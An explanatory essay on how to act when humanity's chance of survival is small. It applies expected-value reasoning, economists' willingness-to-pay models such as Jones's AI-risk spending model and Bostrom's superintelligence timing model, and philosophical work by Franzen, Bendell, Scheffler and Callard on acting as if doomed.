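# How to act when humanity's chance of survival is small

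## The choice when survival is unlikely

A large asteroid, an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war severe enough to stop farming, or perhaps advanced artificial intelligence could end the human species. Most of the literature on these dangers is about how likely they are and how to prevent them. A smaller body of work in decision theory, economics and moral philosophy is about how people should act if prevention will probably fail. Suppose that humanity has a 2 percent chance of surviving. Someone with a year of work or a sum of money to give can use it to try to raise that chance, or to do things that are good now whether or not humanity survives.

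Writing for the Millennium Alliance for Humanity and the Biosphere (MAHB), a Stanford network concerned with environmental collapse, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and his wife and co-author Anne Ehrlich recalled a disagreement with their friend Jim Brown, an ecologist. The Ehrlichs thought there was about a 10 percent chance of avoiding a collapse of civilisation, and were willing to struggle to make it 11. Brown put the chance at 1 percent and was working to make it 1.1. The Ehrlichs' reason was concern for their grandchildren and great-grandchildren. In *The Food Threat to Human Civilization*, a column for Project Syndicate, they said it was to benefit future generations.

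The 10 percent figure is Paul Ehrlich's guess, and his guesses have a poor reputation. His obituary in Stanford Magazine, *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth*, cites critics who faulted him for never admitting that his 1968 forecast of worldwide famine was wrong. Nothing below depends on the 10 percent figure being right.

Brown and the Ehrlichs hoped for the same proportional gain, a tenth of the existing chance, but the Ehrlichs' gain is ten times larger in percentage points. Their rise from 10 to 11 percent would save civilisation in one more case out of a hundred, while Brown's rise from 1 to 1.1 percent would save it in one more case out of a thousand. If both parties value saving civilisation equally, the Ehrlichs' gain is worth ten times as much as Brown's. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance of survival adds only one more chance in a million.

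### The break-even test

Write N for the near-term good that an act brings, meaning the value people enjoy before the danger strikes, whether or not extinction follows. Write p for the survival probability and V for the value of survival, which is what humanity gains by getting through. The expected value of the act is

N + pV.

The calculation has no term for extinction because nothing of value follows it. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses the same calculation, but it extends "near-term" to 2100 and treats any future worth less than a thousandth of the best feasible one as lost.

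Now compare two acts. Acting as if doomed yields near-term good N₀ and leaves the survival probability at p₀. Effort yields N₁, which is smaller because effort costs something, and lifts the probability to p₁. Effort is better when N₁ + p₁V exceeds N₀ + p₀V, or, rearranged, when

(p₁ − p₀)V > N₀ − N₁.

Trying to raise humanity's chance of survival, p, is worthwhile if the increase in p times the value of survival, V, exceeds the near-term good given up. The starting level of p doesn't affect this comparison. If V and the near-term sacrifice are the same, raising p from 2 to 3 percent is worthwhile whenever raising it from 50 to 51 percent is. So "we are almost certainly doomed" is a reason to stop trying only if a low p also shrinks the increase we can achieve, lowers V, or requires a larger sacrifice.

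A quoted 2 percent chance of survival may already include the effect of people continuing to work on the problem. In that case 2 percent is p₁, the chance with effort, and everyone's work together adds at most two percentage points. If 2 percent is instead the chance when nobody tries, effort could add up to 98 points.

The economist Charles Jones reaches the same test by calculus. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, has a typical person divide income between consumption c and spending x on safety, where the extinction risk δ(x) falls as x rises. Spending is right when

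u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV.

Here u′(c) is the value of the last unit of consumption given up, −δ′(x) is the reduction in risk from spending that unit on safety, and β discounts later value. This condition includes the slope of the risk but not its level. The level appears when Jones rewrites the condition for use with real numbers. The ratio of safety spending to consumption then equals the product of three factors: the elasticity of the risk (the percentage fall in risk from a 1 percent increase in spending), the risk, and the value of remaining life in years of consumption. If these are 0.01, 1 percent and 180, the ratio is 1.8 percent.

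The two versions agree. An elasticity measures proportional change, so it must be multiplied by the level to give an absolute change. If the risk rises from 1 to 98 percent while the elasticity and the value of life stay fixed, the product grows ninety-eight-fold. If the slope stays fixed instead, the recommended spending does not change. Any argument that a high risk in itself calls for more effort, or for less, relies on an assumption about how effort affects the risk.

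### What one percentage point is worth

The left side of the test can be large even if V includes no future people. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argued that a chance of destroying the Earth is at least as bad as that chance multiplied by 6.5 billion certain deaths, the world population at the time. The U.S. Census Bureau projects a population of 8.2 billion for July 2026 (*World Population Day*, 2026). One percentage point of survival is then worth about 82 million expected lives, and a tenth of a point about 8 million. On this count, someone who could save ten people for certain should work on survival instead if that work would raise the probability of survival by more than about 1.2 parts in a billion.

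Even this comparison slightly understates the case for effort, because a person saved from another cause of death can expect fewer additional years than a person saved from extinction. In one of Jones's examples, a person has 40 years left to live and the danger is 10 years away. Saving that person from a car crash today gives 10 certain years, and 30 more only if humanity survives. At a survival probability of 2 percent, that comes to 10.6 expected years, compared with 30 for averting the extinction. A low p thus lowers the cost side of the test. It also lowers the value of savings meant for after the danger, since money is worth little to people who die. People are therefore willing to pay more for safety when their risk of death is higher, which economists call the dead-anyway effect.

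Not everyone will accept N + pV as the right sum. *Probing the Improbable* could set aside the dispute over risk aversion because a risk-averse person considers a small chance of catastrophe at least as bad as the expected loss. But when survival is unlikely, risk aversion can favor the certain near-term good over the unlikely V. A risk-averse person may then give up near-term good only for a larger expected gain from V.

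The larger dispute is over who counts in V. Jones leaves future generations out of his main calculation and shows that including them only requires adding a term to V. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, calls this addition controversial because it is unclear who loses when future people never exist. He also warns that catastrophe policy should rest on the majority view, which may differ from the view of whoever does the calculation.

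### How a low chance can shrink the prize

If humanity faces the danger only once, V can stay large however small p is. If the danger recurs, V shrinks as the risk grows. If it recurs every century with the same risk r, and each century survived is worth v, then surviving this century is worth v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v and so on, which sums to v/r. That is five centuries' worth of value at a risk of 20 percent and barely more than one at 98 percent, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about five times as much in the safer world. Halving this century's risk, however, is worth (r/2)(v/r), or half a century's value, whatever the initial risk. The *Summary* of *High Risk, Low Reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, reports this last result for his simple model.

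A world that needs rescuing from catastrophe may also have a less valuable future if it survives. Forethought illustrates this with two equally likely states. In a well-run world, the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent and the surviving future is worth 19 percent of the best feasible one. In a badly run world, the figures are 38 percent and 1 percent. The average surviving future across the two is worth 10 percent. But anyone who learns that catastrophe would have come without their help should be 95 percent sure that they live in the badly run world, since the odds are 38 to 2. They should then expect the surviving future to be worth only 1.9 percent, about a fifth of the original average. The numbers are invented, and Forethought concedes that riskier worlds could instead have better futures.

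The chance of survival, p, directly affects the value of work that makes a surviving future better rather than likelier, because such work helps only if humanity survives. With survival at 80 percent and the surviving future at 10 percent of its potential, Forethought calculates that a percentage point of quality is worth eight times a percentage point of survival. If survival is instead at 2 percent, the same formula makes a point of quality worth a fifth as much as a point of survival. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds a practical difficulty. If humanity survives against the odds, something unexpected must have caused it, perhaps a coup or the loss of most human knowledge, and today's plans may suit such a world badly or do harm in it.

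### Odds and log odds

The odds of survival are the chance of survival, p, divided by the chance of extinction, 1 − p. A 10 percent chance of survival means odds of 1 to 9. The log odds are the logarithm of the odds, measured in bits when the base is 2. Adding one bit doubles the odds.

| Survival probability | Odds | Log odds, in bits | Probability after one more bit | Gain, in percentage points |
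|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.6 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −3.2 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3.2 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 6.6 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

On this scale the Ehrlichs hoped for a gain of 0.15 bits and Brown for 0.14. These are almost the same, although their estimates of civilisation's chance of survival differed tenfold. Log odds are useful to people who disagree about p because they can often still agree on how many bits an effort would add. But the value of an effort depends on how much it raises p itself, so a bit is worth far more in the middle of the table than at either end. Whether the same effort adds the same number of bits at every level of p is an empirical question, and the answer differs from danger to danger.

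### Which dangers fit the model

Economists call a risk exogenous if it is fixed whatever people do, and endogenous if it depends on their behaviour. If the whole danger is exogenous, effort cannot raise p, so it fails the test however large V is. Most real dangers are probably a mixture of the two. In Jones's baseline case, half of a 1 percent risk is fixed and the other half shrinks as spending grows.

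Whether the risk is fixed or depends on what people do can reverse a policy. Tsur and Zemel's *Endogenous Discounting and Climate Policy* (2009) studies the risk of abrupt climate change. Planners mark down later benefits by a discount rate, and the yearly chance of catastrophe adds to that rate, because benefits after a catastrophe may never arrive. If that chance is fixed, it is a reason to give the future less weight. But emissions raise the chance, so the discount rate depends on policy. Tsur and Zemel conclude that emissions should stop altogether at a finite date, so that the risk vanishes in the long run. In an unregulated market, emitters ignore this effect and emit too much. Despair may also affect the risk. Kloor's *The Merchants of Doom* quotes the Ehrlichs' story and calls the belief that it is already too late self-defeating, which can be true only if the risk depends on behaviour.

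Another assumption of the model is that the outcome is all or nothing, which fits extinction. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister and economist Andrew Leigh said that extinction is more than a very large shock because it takes away all future welfare. The harm from warming, by contrast, grows with the temperature. If the world misses a target of 1.5 degrees, stopping at 1.7 is still better than stopping at 2, and no threshold makes further effort pointless.

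Collapse, the danger in the Ehrlichs' story, is less final than extinction. On the MAHB blog, they added that Brown might have been optimistic and that it was perhaps time to prepare for a relatively soft "landing". This advice makes sense for collapse because some value, D, would remain after failure. The expected value becomes N + pV + (1 − p)D, and an effort that raises D helps with probability 1 − p, so the case for preparing a soft landing gets stronger as the odds get worse. With extinction, D is zero and there is no landing to prepare for, so an argument for giving up on prevention that works for collapse may fail.

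People take three competing positions on the extinction case. Supporters of an all-in strategy hold that V is so large that almost any increase in the survival probability is worth what is given up for it, so nearly all available resources should go into raising it. Those who favour acting as if doomed hold that the gain anyone can make is too small or too doubtful to justify sacrificing near-term good, and that people should live and give as though p were exactly zero. Others would improve the odds wherever effort passes the test, but would not stake everything on a rescue that will probably not come.

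## The case for staking everything on survival

*Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1996) illustrates the dead-anyway effect with a patient who has a fatal disease and may sensibly spend almost everything on a small chance of a cure. Supporters of an all-in strategy can argue that humanity, with a survival probability of a few percent, is in the patient's position and should do the same.

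### What a chance of survival is worth

Take a person with wealth w, no heirs and no insurance. Let u(w) be the value of being alive with that wealth, and count death as zero. Write π for this person's own chance of survival, since p already stands for humanity's. Expected utility is then πu(w). A small increase dπ in the chance of survival adds u(w)dπ. A small payment dm hurts only if the person lives to miss the money, so it costs πu′(w)dm, where u′(w) is the value of the last unit of money. The person breaks even when the gain equals the cost, which gives

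dm/dπ = u(w) / (πu′(w)).

The left side is willingness to pay per unit of survival. Halving π, the chance of survival, doubles it. Jones notes that American agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, someone almost sure to live would pay about $1,000 to raise their chance of survival by a hundredth of a percentage point. With only a 2 percent chance of living, the same person would pay about $50,000 for the same increase.

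The formula also means that equal proportional gains in the chance of survival are worth equal amounts of money. Brown's hoped-for rise from 1 to 1.1 percent would be worth as much to such a person as the Ehrlichs' rise from 10 to 11 percent, even though the smaller rise averts disaster a tenth as often.

### Zeckhauser's roulette

In *Another Rationality Test* (2011), a post on the blog The Big Questions, the economist Steven Landsburg presents a puzzle based on ideas of Zeckhauser and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Kidnappers force someone with no heirs to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, but first offer to sell some of the bullets. In one version the gun holds two bullets and the victim can buy both. In the other it holds four and the victim can buy only one. The two offers are worth the same, but Landsburg writes that almost everyone would pay more to remove both of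 two bullets, and he admits that he would have too.

He argues that removing both bullets from a six-chamber gun must be worth the same as removing the only bullet from a three-chamber gun, because each ends a one-in-three risk of death. Now suppose that the kidnappers first toss a coin, shooting the victim outright if it lands tails and using the three-chamber gun if it lands heads. The coin should not change how much the victim would pay to remove the bullet, because a dead victim has no use for money, and if the coin lands heads, the choice is the same as before. But the coin toss followed by the three-chamber gun is equivalent to a six-chamber gun with four bullets, only one of which the victim can pay to remove.

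Algebra gives the same answer. The most a person will pay, m, satisfies

π₁u(w − m) = π₀u(w),

where π₀ and π₁ are the chances of survival before and after the purchase. Buying one of four bullets raises the chance from 1/3 to 1/2, and buying both of two raises it from 2/3 to 1. The ratio of π₀ to π₁ is 2/3 in both cases, so m is the same whatever the shape of u.

A participant in *Zeckhauser's roulette*, a discussion on LessWrong, imagines a gun with a trillion chambers. Two are empty, one holds a bullet that the victim can pay to remove, and the rest hold bullets that can't be removed. The victim's chance of survival is two in a trillion, but removing the one bullet is still worth as much as eliminating a one-in-three risk of death. If this reasoning carries over to humanity, no chance of survival is too small to be worth a large sacrifice.

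People's intuitions are often the opposite. Pratt and Zeckhauser cite a version of the Russian roulette problem, discussed by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people value going from one bullet to none more than going from four to three. A rational player with no heirs would pay more to go from four to three, because that raises the chance of survival by a larger proportion. People seem to give extra weight to certainty, so they may undervalue safety when complete safety is impossible.

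### From one patient to the whole species

Several people in the LessWrong discussion objected that money usually keeps some value after its owner dies, since it can go to family or to a good cause. This objection doesn't apply to extinction, which leaves no family or cause to receive the money, so in this respect the formula fits the end of humanity better than the death of one person.

But the roulette player has no time to spend money between the payment and the shot, while humanity may have years. Take again the person with 40 years left to live and a danger 10 years away. Suppose they can spread their money freely over the years, earn no interest, and have logarithmic utility, so that each doubling of a year's spending adds the same value. The best plan gives each year a share in proportion to the chance of being alive in it. The value of an extra unit of money is then proportional to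 the expected number of years the money has to cover, which is 10 + 30p, where p is the chance of surviving the danger. That is 40 years if survival is certain and 10.6 if p is 2 percent, so near-certain extinction cuts the value of money to about a quarter. In the roulette, a 2 percent chance of survival would cut it to a fiftieth.

A small chance of survival mainly reduces the value of things meant for later, such as pension savings, half-built railways and research that would pay off in fifty years. An all-in strategy can divert these resources to survival with little sacrifice. Food, leisure and medical care in the years before the danger keep most of their value.

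Pratt and Zeckhauser themselves would remove the dead-anyway effect from public policy. A dying patient spends money that has lost most of its value to the patient, but a health service spends money from everyone, most of whom will live and still have a use for it. They ask what people would agree to before learning who will fall ill. If all are equally wealthy, they would agree that the last dollar should buy the same reduction in risk wherever the service spends it. That seems right for a health budget. With extinction, however, the people who pay are also the people at risk, and they all face the same odds. The correction adjusts for a dollar being worth less to people in danger than to the average payer, so it changes nothing when everyone is in the same danger.

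A more serious problem for the all-in strategy is what they call the high-payment effect. Each payment leaves the payer poorer, so the next one is a greater sacrifice. In their worked example, a person with 50 units of wealth would pay 15.7 to cut the risk of death from 25 to 18.75 percent. With the same utility function, in which money keeps a fifth of its value after death, someone whose risk starts at 98 percent would pay about 35 for a cut of the same size. That is a little over twice as much, and it still leaves about 15 units unspent.

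Breyer and Felder (2005) object in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life* that the dead-anyway effect depends on missing insurance markets. In a perfect market, a person can exchange savings for an annuity, an income that stops at death, so no savings are left unused when they die. If they have no heirs, their willingness to pay for survival still rises with risk, but this is because the same savings buy a larger annuity when the risk of death is higher, which makes survivors richer and each dollar less valuable to them. If they have heirs, the relationship can reverse, because a family that loses a breadwinner may need each dollar more. Annuities don't help against extinction, because they pay survivors from the savings of those who die, and in this case either everyone survives or no one does.

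The evidence on what people would pay to reduce a risk is mixed. *Baseline risk and marginal willingness to pay for health risk reduction* (Gerking, Adamowicz and colleagues, 2017) uses answers from 2,211 American parents about heart disease. The parents estimated their own risk and one child's by colouring squares on a grid of 100. They then said whether they would buy an imaginary vaccine that cut the risk by a stated percentage, at prices from $10 to $160. The higher the starting risk, the less they would pay for each percentage point removed, which is the opposite of what the dead-anyway effect predicts. When the starting risk was 40 percent below average, they would pay at least 70 percent more per point.

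This is weak evidence about extinction. Sick people can still use money, and some need it more than healthy people do. The study's design may also explain much of the result. If parents would pay a fixed amount for a given percentage cut in risk, a 40 percent lower starting risk would by itself raise the price per point by 67 percent. Gerking and colleagues also list earlier studies with results in both directions, and two that found no relationship.

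### How much Jones's model would spend

In Jones's model, people pay for safety by giving up consumption they were certain to enjoy before the danger arrived, so the dead-anyway effect does not affect his results. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. He does not claim that this was the right amount. But if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

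How much of that to spend depends on what the money achieves. Jones assumes that risk falls along the curve

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, N is the number of people, x is what each spends, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones's baseline assumes that the risk is 1 percent, that spending can remove half of it, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. If δ₀ is 0.5 percent, the figure falls to 8.3 percent. When Jones draws the parameters at random from wide ranges, the best amount averages above 8 percent. In some cases it is zero, mostly where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that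 he could not say exactly what the right number is.

These risks are far lower than the ones an all-in strategy is meant for. Raising only the risk, δ₀, to 98 percent in Jones's equation gives optimal spending of about 60 percent of GDP. But this assumes that money could remove 49 percentage points of risk, which is much more hopeful than what most people who expect extinction have in mind. If money could remove at most two of the 98 points, the optimum would be about 30 percent of GDP, the same as for a 4 percent risk that money could halve. If it could remove less than about an eighth of a point, the optimum would be to spend nothing.

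Even the 60 percent figure is well short of everything, because the more consumption people give up, the more they miss each further cut. According to Klement, in the investment newsletter *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, Jones's figure rises to 29.5 percent of GDP if people value the lives of their children and grandchildren.

### Bostrom's rule

Spending nearly everything on survival is justified only if V is far larger than the value of the lives of people now alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a rule of thumb for altruists that in effect assumes this. The rule is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects), and it gives no weight to near-term good. *Nick Bostrom an introduction draft*, a reading guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives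 two reasons to prioritise preventing such catastrophes: the common-sense thought that not dying comes first, and the possible size of the future.

The case rests mainly on the second ground. Suppose that survival would lead to 8.2 trillion further lives. Raising the chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point would then add 8.2 billion expected lives, as many as there are people alive today. Hardly any sacrifice by the present generation would be too large for that gain, unless one refuses to count small probabilities.

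In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that staking everything on survival goes too far. Longtermists give great weight to the far future, so they can end up calling for less risk even when that demands extreme sacrifices from the present generation. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot base policy on that, and they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophe. Jones's results also support spending more, but perhaps a tenth or a third of GDP. The case for spending nearly all of it still depends on counting future generations.

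Bostrom's rule also makes long shots attractive when survival is unlikely. If p is 2 percent, a scheme that would leave humanity with a 3 percent chance is an improvement, provided the 3 percent accounts for the harm the scheme would do if it failed. The same scheme would be absurd if p were 90 percent, because it would cut the chance of survival to 3 percent.

### One large bet or many small ones

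Someone who cares only about the chance of success must still decide whether to put everything into one scheme or to spread it over many. Imagine a gambler who has ten units of money and needs twenty. Each bet pays even money and wins with probability 0.45. Staking all ten at once succeeds 45 percent of the time. Betting one unit at a time, until the money reaches twenty or runs out, succeeds with probability

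1 / (1 + (0.55/0.45)¹⁰),

which is about 12 percent. The casino keeps a tenth of every unit staked on average, and the cautious gambler makes about 76 bets, so the casino has many more chances to take its share. Mathematicians use the name bold play for staking everything at each turn, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

| Size of each bet | Chance of reaching twenty if each bet wins with probability 0.45 | Chance if each bet wins with probability 0.55 |
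|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 45% | 55% |
| 5 units | 40% | 60% |
| 2 units | 27% | 73% |
| 1 unit | 12% | 88% |

The last column shows how much the odds of each bet matter. When they favour the gambler, small stakes are better even from a poor starting position. For a gambler who starts with two units and has a 0.55 chance of winning each bet, one-unit bets reach twenty units about a third of the time, while bold play does so about one time in seven. Being far behind therefore justifies a desperate gamble only if the ordinary, gradual approach is also losing ground on average.

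The gambler also has a fixed target, so nineteen units are worth no more to the gambler than none. Preventing extinction is often similar. If two missions to deflect an asteroid would each need the whole budget, splitting it between them would be a mistake because both would fail. But staking everything on survival means giving up near-term good, which has value even if humanity doesn't survive. Similarly, a gambler who could enjoy the ten units tonight might reasonably keep some of them.

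The gambler also knows the odds, which people facing a new danger rarely do. Someone who thinks the chance of winning each bet is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.55 has a 50 percent chance of success with either a single large bet or a series of one-unit bets. Starting small and switching to bold play if the first bets go badly is slightly better than either fixed plan, because the early wins and losses are evidence about the odds.

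### Gambling because everyone dies anyway

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The condition is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and most people now alive will die within several decades unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom thinks this comparison is better than the one some critics make to Russian roulette with the human species.

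In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If its arrival goes well, he assumes, new medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Write x for the risk of that. Launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

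or when x is below about 97 percent. The reasoning resembles the dead-anyway effect, with years of life in place of money. People who will die soon in any case have little to lose.

The 97 percent depends on giving full weight to years many centuries away. Bostrom also considers a discount rate of 3 percent a year, which lowers the limit to about 44 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, with no discounting, the limit would be 33 percent. Ordinary caution lowers the limit further, as Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

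Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is usually less than ten years, because people keep dying in the meantime. Delays are longest when safety improves fairly slowly. If the initial risk is extremely high and safety hardly improves, the best choice in the model is never to launch. In a more detailed version, he often finds it best to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years, since researchers could learn most once they had the system to study. Old and sick people should prefer an earlier launch than young and healthy people should.

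In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic discussing *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on LessWrong expected people to quote the paper in support of speeding up, although it sets aside almost every moral and practical problem. The reply was that a view limited to existing people might be one part of a more plausible ethics, and that nobody was offering it as the whole. Some of the missing practical considerations weaken the case for taking high risks, as Houlden (2024) found in *The AI Dilemma* when he extended an earlier model by Jones to allow for economic growth without advanced AI.

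The larger problem for a strategy of staking everything on survival is that Bostrom's gamble may lower humanity's chance of surviving. His calculation counts only people now alive and gives the species no value beyond their lives. In the 2026 paper, he notes that his 2003 work, which counted future generations, found that even very long delays could be best if they lowered existential risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly reports that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, while selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher one.

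The interests of present and future people no longer conflict if humanity has little chance of surviving without the gamble. If only 2 percent of possible futures without a launch contain any survivors, and waiting would not improve the odds, then a launch with a 10 percent chance of going well is better for both groups.

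## The case for acting as if extinction is certain

Under an all-in strategy, people give up things they would certainly enjoy for an attempt to save humanity that will probably fail. The opposite advice is to keep those things and abandon the attempt. Some people draw this conclusion from the Doomsday argument that the number of humans born so far is evidence that not many more will follow. They suggest that if doom is inevitable, everyone might as well have a good time first.

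Someone can regard extinction as the worst thing that could happen and still act as if it is certain, because they see nothing useful to do about it. When nobody can tell whether a plan would help or do harm, its expected effect on p is about zero, so even an enormous V is no reason to carry it out. The value of a meal with friends, or of relieving a patient's pain, doesn't depend on V or on knowing how to raise p.

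The best-known writers who tell people to stop hoping for a rescue, however, are writing about climate change.

### Franzen, Bendell and the lost war

The novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in *What If We Stopped Pretending?* (2019), an essay for the New Yorker, that the world will not keep global warming below two degrees Celsius. To meet that target, every major polluting country would have to shut down much of its energy and transport infrastructure. Governments would have to spend vast sums without wasting them, and huge numbers of people would have to accept high taxes and a changed way of life without revolting. Franzen wrote that he could run ten thousand scenarios through his mental model and the world would not meet the target in any of them. He concluded that all-out war on climate change "made sense only as long as it was winnable".

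Franzen thinks false hope does harm. A billion dollars spent on high-speed trains can't be spent on disaster preparation or humanitarian relief. Hope can also make people complacent, because someone who thinks stopping climate change is the only thing worth doing may vote for green candidates, cycle to work and feel they have done all they can. Franzen would rather people also fought smaller battles they might win. His example is the Homeless Garden Project, a farm in Santa Cruz that has offered homeless people work and company for nearly thirty years. Such projects may help in a hotter future, but he values them mainly because they are good today.

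Yet Franzen does not act as if doomed. He says halving emissions would soften the immediate effects of warming and postpone the point of no return, and that preventing even one devastating hurricane would be worth the effort. He even accepts people investing much of what they have in the long shot, as long as they don't invest everything.

In *Deep Adaptation* (2018), Jem Bendell, a professor at the University of Cumbria, interprets the evidence as indicating "inevitable collapse, probable catastrophe and possible extinction". By collapse he means an uneven end to people's normal sources of food, shelter, security and meaning. The original abstract presents inevitable collapse as a fact, but in his 2020 revision Bendell calls this his belief and says the paper does not prove it. He asks communities what they want to keep, what they need to let go of, what older ways of living they could bring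 back, and whom they should make peace with.

Bendell refuses to treat extinction as certain. He describes online groups in which thousands of people believe it is near, and says the idea can lead him to focus on truth, love and joy in the present, but also to lose interest in planning. He always comes back to the conclusion that nobody knows, and he warns that ignoring the future might backfire. He still calls for ambitious cuts in carbon emissions.

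Franzen's essay drew angry replies. In Current Affairs' *Franzen’s Privileged Climate Resignation Is Deadly And Useless* (2019), a critic summed up his advice as gardening and being nice, and called it neither scientifically valid nor morally acceptable. Climate scientists also disputed his reading of the evidence, according to KQED's *Jonathan Franzen Says It’s Too Late for Us on Climate Change*. Writing for Vox, Sigal Samuel (2019) pointed to his premise that the climate will spin out of control if warming reaches two degrees. Without such a threshold, harm grows with temperature, so partial success is still worthwhile. Seán Schmitz (2019), in *Giving up false hope*, defended Franzen's fatalism as possibly more inspiring than unrealistic optimism. But even if fatalism inspires people, that doesn't show that two degrees is the only target worth having.

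This reply to Franzen only partly applies to extinction, which is all or nothing. But the chance of extinction and its date still come in degrees. If everyone would otherwise die in ten years, a delay of one year would give today's population about 8.2 billion more years of life, even if extinction remained certain. In the formula N + pV, that gain belongs to N, the near-term good. Someone acting as if doomed should therefore want the delay as much as anyone else, and has no reason to abandon work that could postpone extinction.

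Some of Franzen's advice also doesn't apply to extinction. He argues that fair elections, working courts and a free press matter more as the climate worsens, because people will need them in the chaos to come. Like the Ehrlichs' advice to prepare a soft landing, this assumes that people will survive the disaster.

### What Scheffler thinks would lose its point

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) asked what people would still care about if they knew that humanity was about to end. He raised the question in *The Afterlife*, lectures that later became part of his book *Death and the Afterlife*. He uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. In his doomsday scenario, you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. He thinks few people would be indifferent to this, although they would never experience it.

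One reason is that the asteroid would kill the people they love. Scheffler sets this reason aside by borrowing a second scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. All humans have become infertile, and no birth has been recorded for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early, but humanity will disappear as the last generation grows old. Scheffler believes this would still horrify people. His "afterlife conjecture" is that they would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and care less about how they went.

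Scheffler expects a project to be especially vulnerable if success may lie well in the future, or if its value comes from helping many people over a long time. Cancer research has both features. A cure may take decades, and even a cure found tomorrow would help patients for only a short time. The same is true of much political activism, and of work to reform institutions, protect the environment or make buildings safer in earthquakes. Traditions are vulnerable too, since part of their purpose is to pass something on. Scheffler is less sure about art and scholarship. A historian studying Bulgarian military history might see no point in going on. Scheffler sees some appeal both in calling this a mistake and in calling it a discovery about what the work was worth.

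People would unsurprisingly abandon a goal they can't reach. Scheffler finds it more striking that they happily pursue goals they don't expect anyone to reach until after their own deaths. Cancer researchers carry on even though they know they will die, perhaps long before a cure. Their work has a point even though everyone now living will die, but it would have none if no later generations followed.

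Two objections offer explanations of the horror that don't involve concern for future people. One is that the last generation would have nobody to look after them in old age. Scheffler answers that people would still see the end of humanity as a catastrophe even if robots could care for them. The other is that people would be upset only because they had expected humanity to continue. He replies that those who grew up knowing they were the last might lack confidence in their activities from the start. These answers are plausible, but they are guesses about how people would react, as Scheffler admits. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, argues that plenty of value and meaning might remain in both scenarios.

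How people would feel is also different from what would be worth doing, and only the latter determines how they should act. Scheffler illustrates the difference with a drug that makes people falsely believe that humanity will survive. Taking it would restore a researcher's enthusiasm but would not make the research useful. Despair might also make people give up activities that were still worthwhile.

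The philosopher Susan Wolf makes this argument in her comments on Scheffler's lectures. They disagree about Alvy Singer, who, at nine, refuses to do his homework in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler says that Alvy might have a point if the end were due soon after his own lifetime. But according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife*, Wolf thinks that even if extinction were imminent, people should still find time and motivation to "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other".

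Wolf and Scheffler nearly agree about helping each other. Scheffler lists relief from severe pain among the things that would matter just as much in an infertile world, and he expects friendship to keep much of its importance. A toothache next year will hurt as much whether or not anyone is born in the next century. Beauty and wisdom are harder cases. A concert next month will still have an audience, but that audience can't make up for the loss to a composer who hoped to be heard in two hundred years.

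### Callard's last generation

In *The End Is Coming* (2020), an essay for The Point, the philosopher Agnes Callard takes Scheffler to believe that knowing "we are the last humans" could cause complete ethical and political collapse. On her reading, he thinks that people without future generations become selfish, prone to cruelty and indifferent to suffering. She feels the force of this, but says he had better be wrong, because there will certainly be a last generation. If its members can't find meaning in their lives, they can't give meaning to the generation before them, which then can't give meaning to the one before it, and so on back to the present.

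This argument needs the strong premise that one generation's activities have meaning only if the next generation's do. If people only need others to live after them, whatever those others' state of mind, then only the last generation's activities lose their meaning. Scheffler's view is closer to this weaker premise. He thinks people need humanity to survive for a healthy and indefinitely long time after their deaths, but not forever. This is little comfort to anyone who expects extinction within their lifetime, since they would belong to the last generation.

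Ethical collapse doesn't follow from Scheffler's claims about value either. If pain still matters in an infertile world, there is still a reason not to cause it. Scheffler does predict apathy, despair and the erosion of social solidarity, but neither philosopher offers evidence on whether people would act on that reason.

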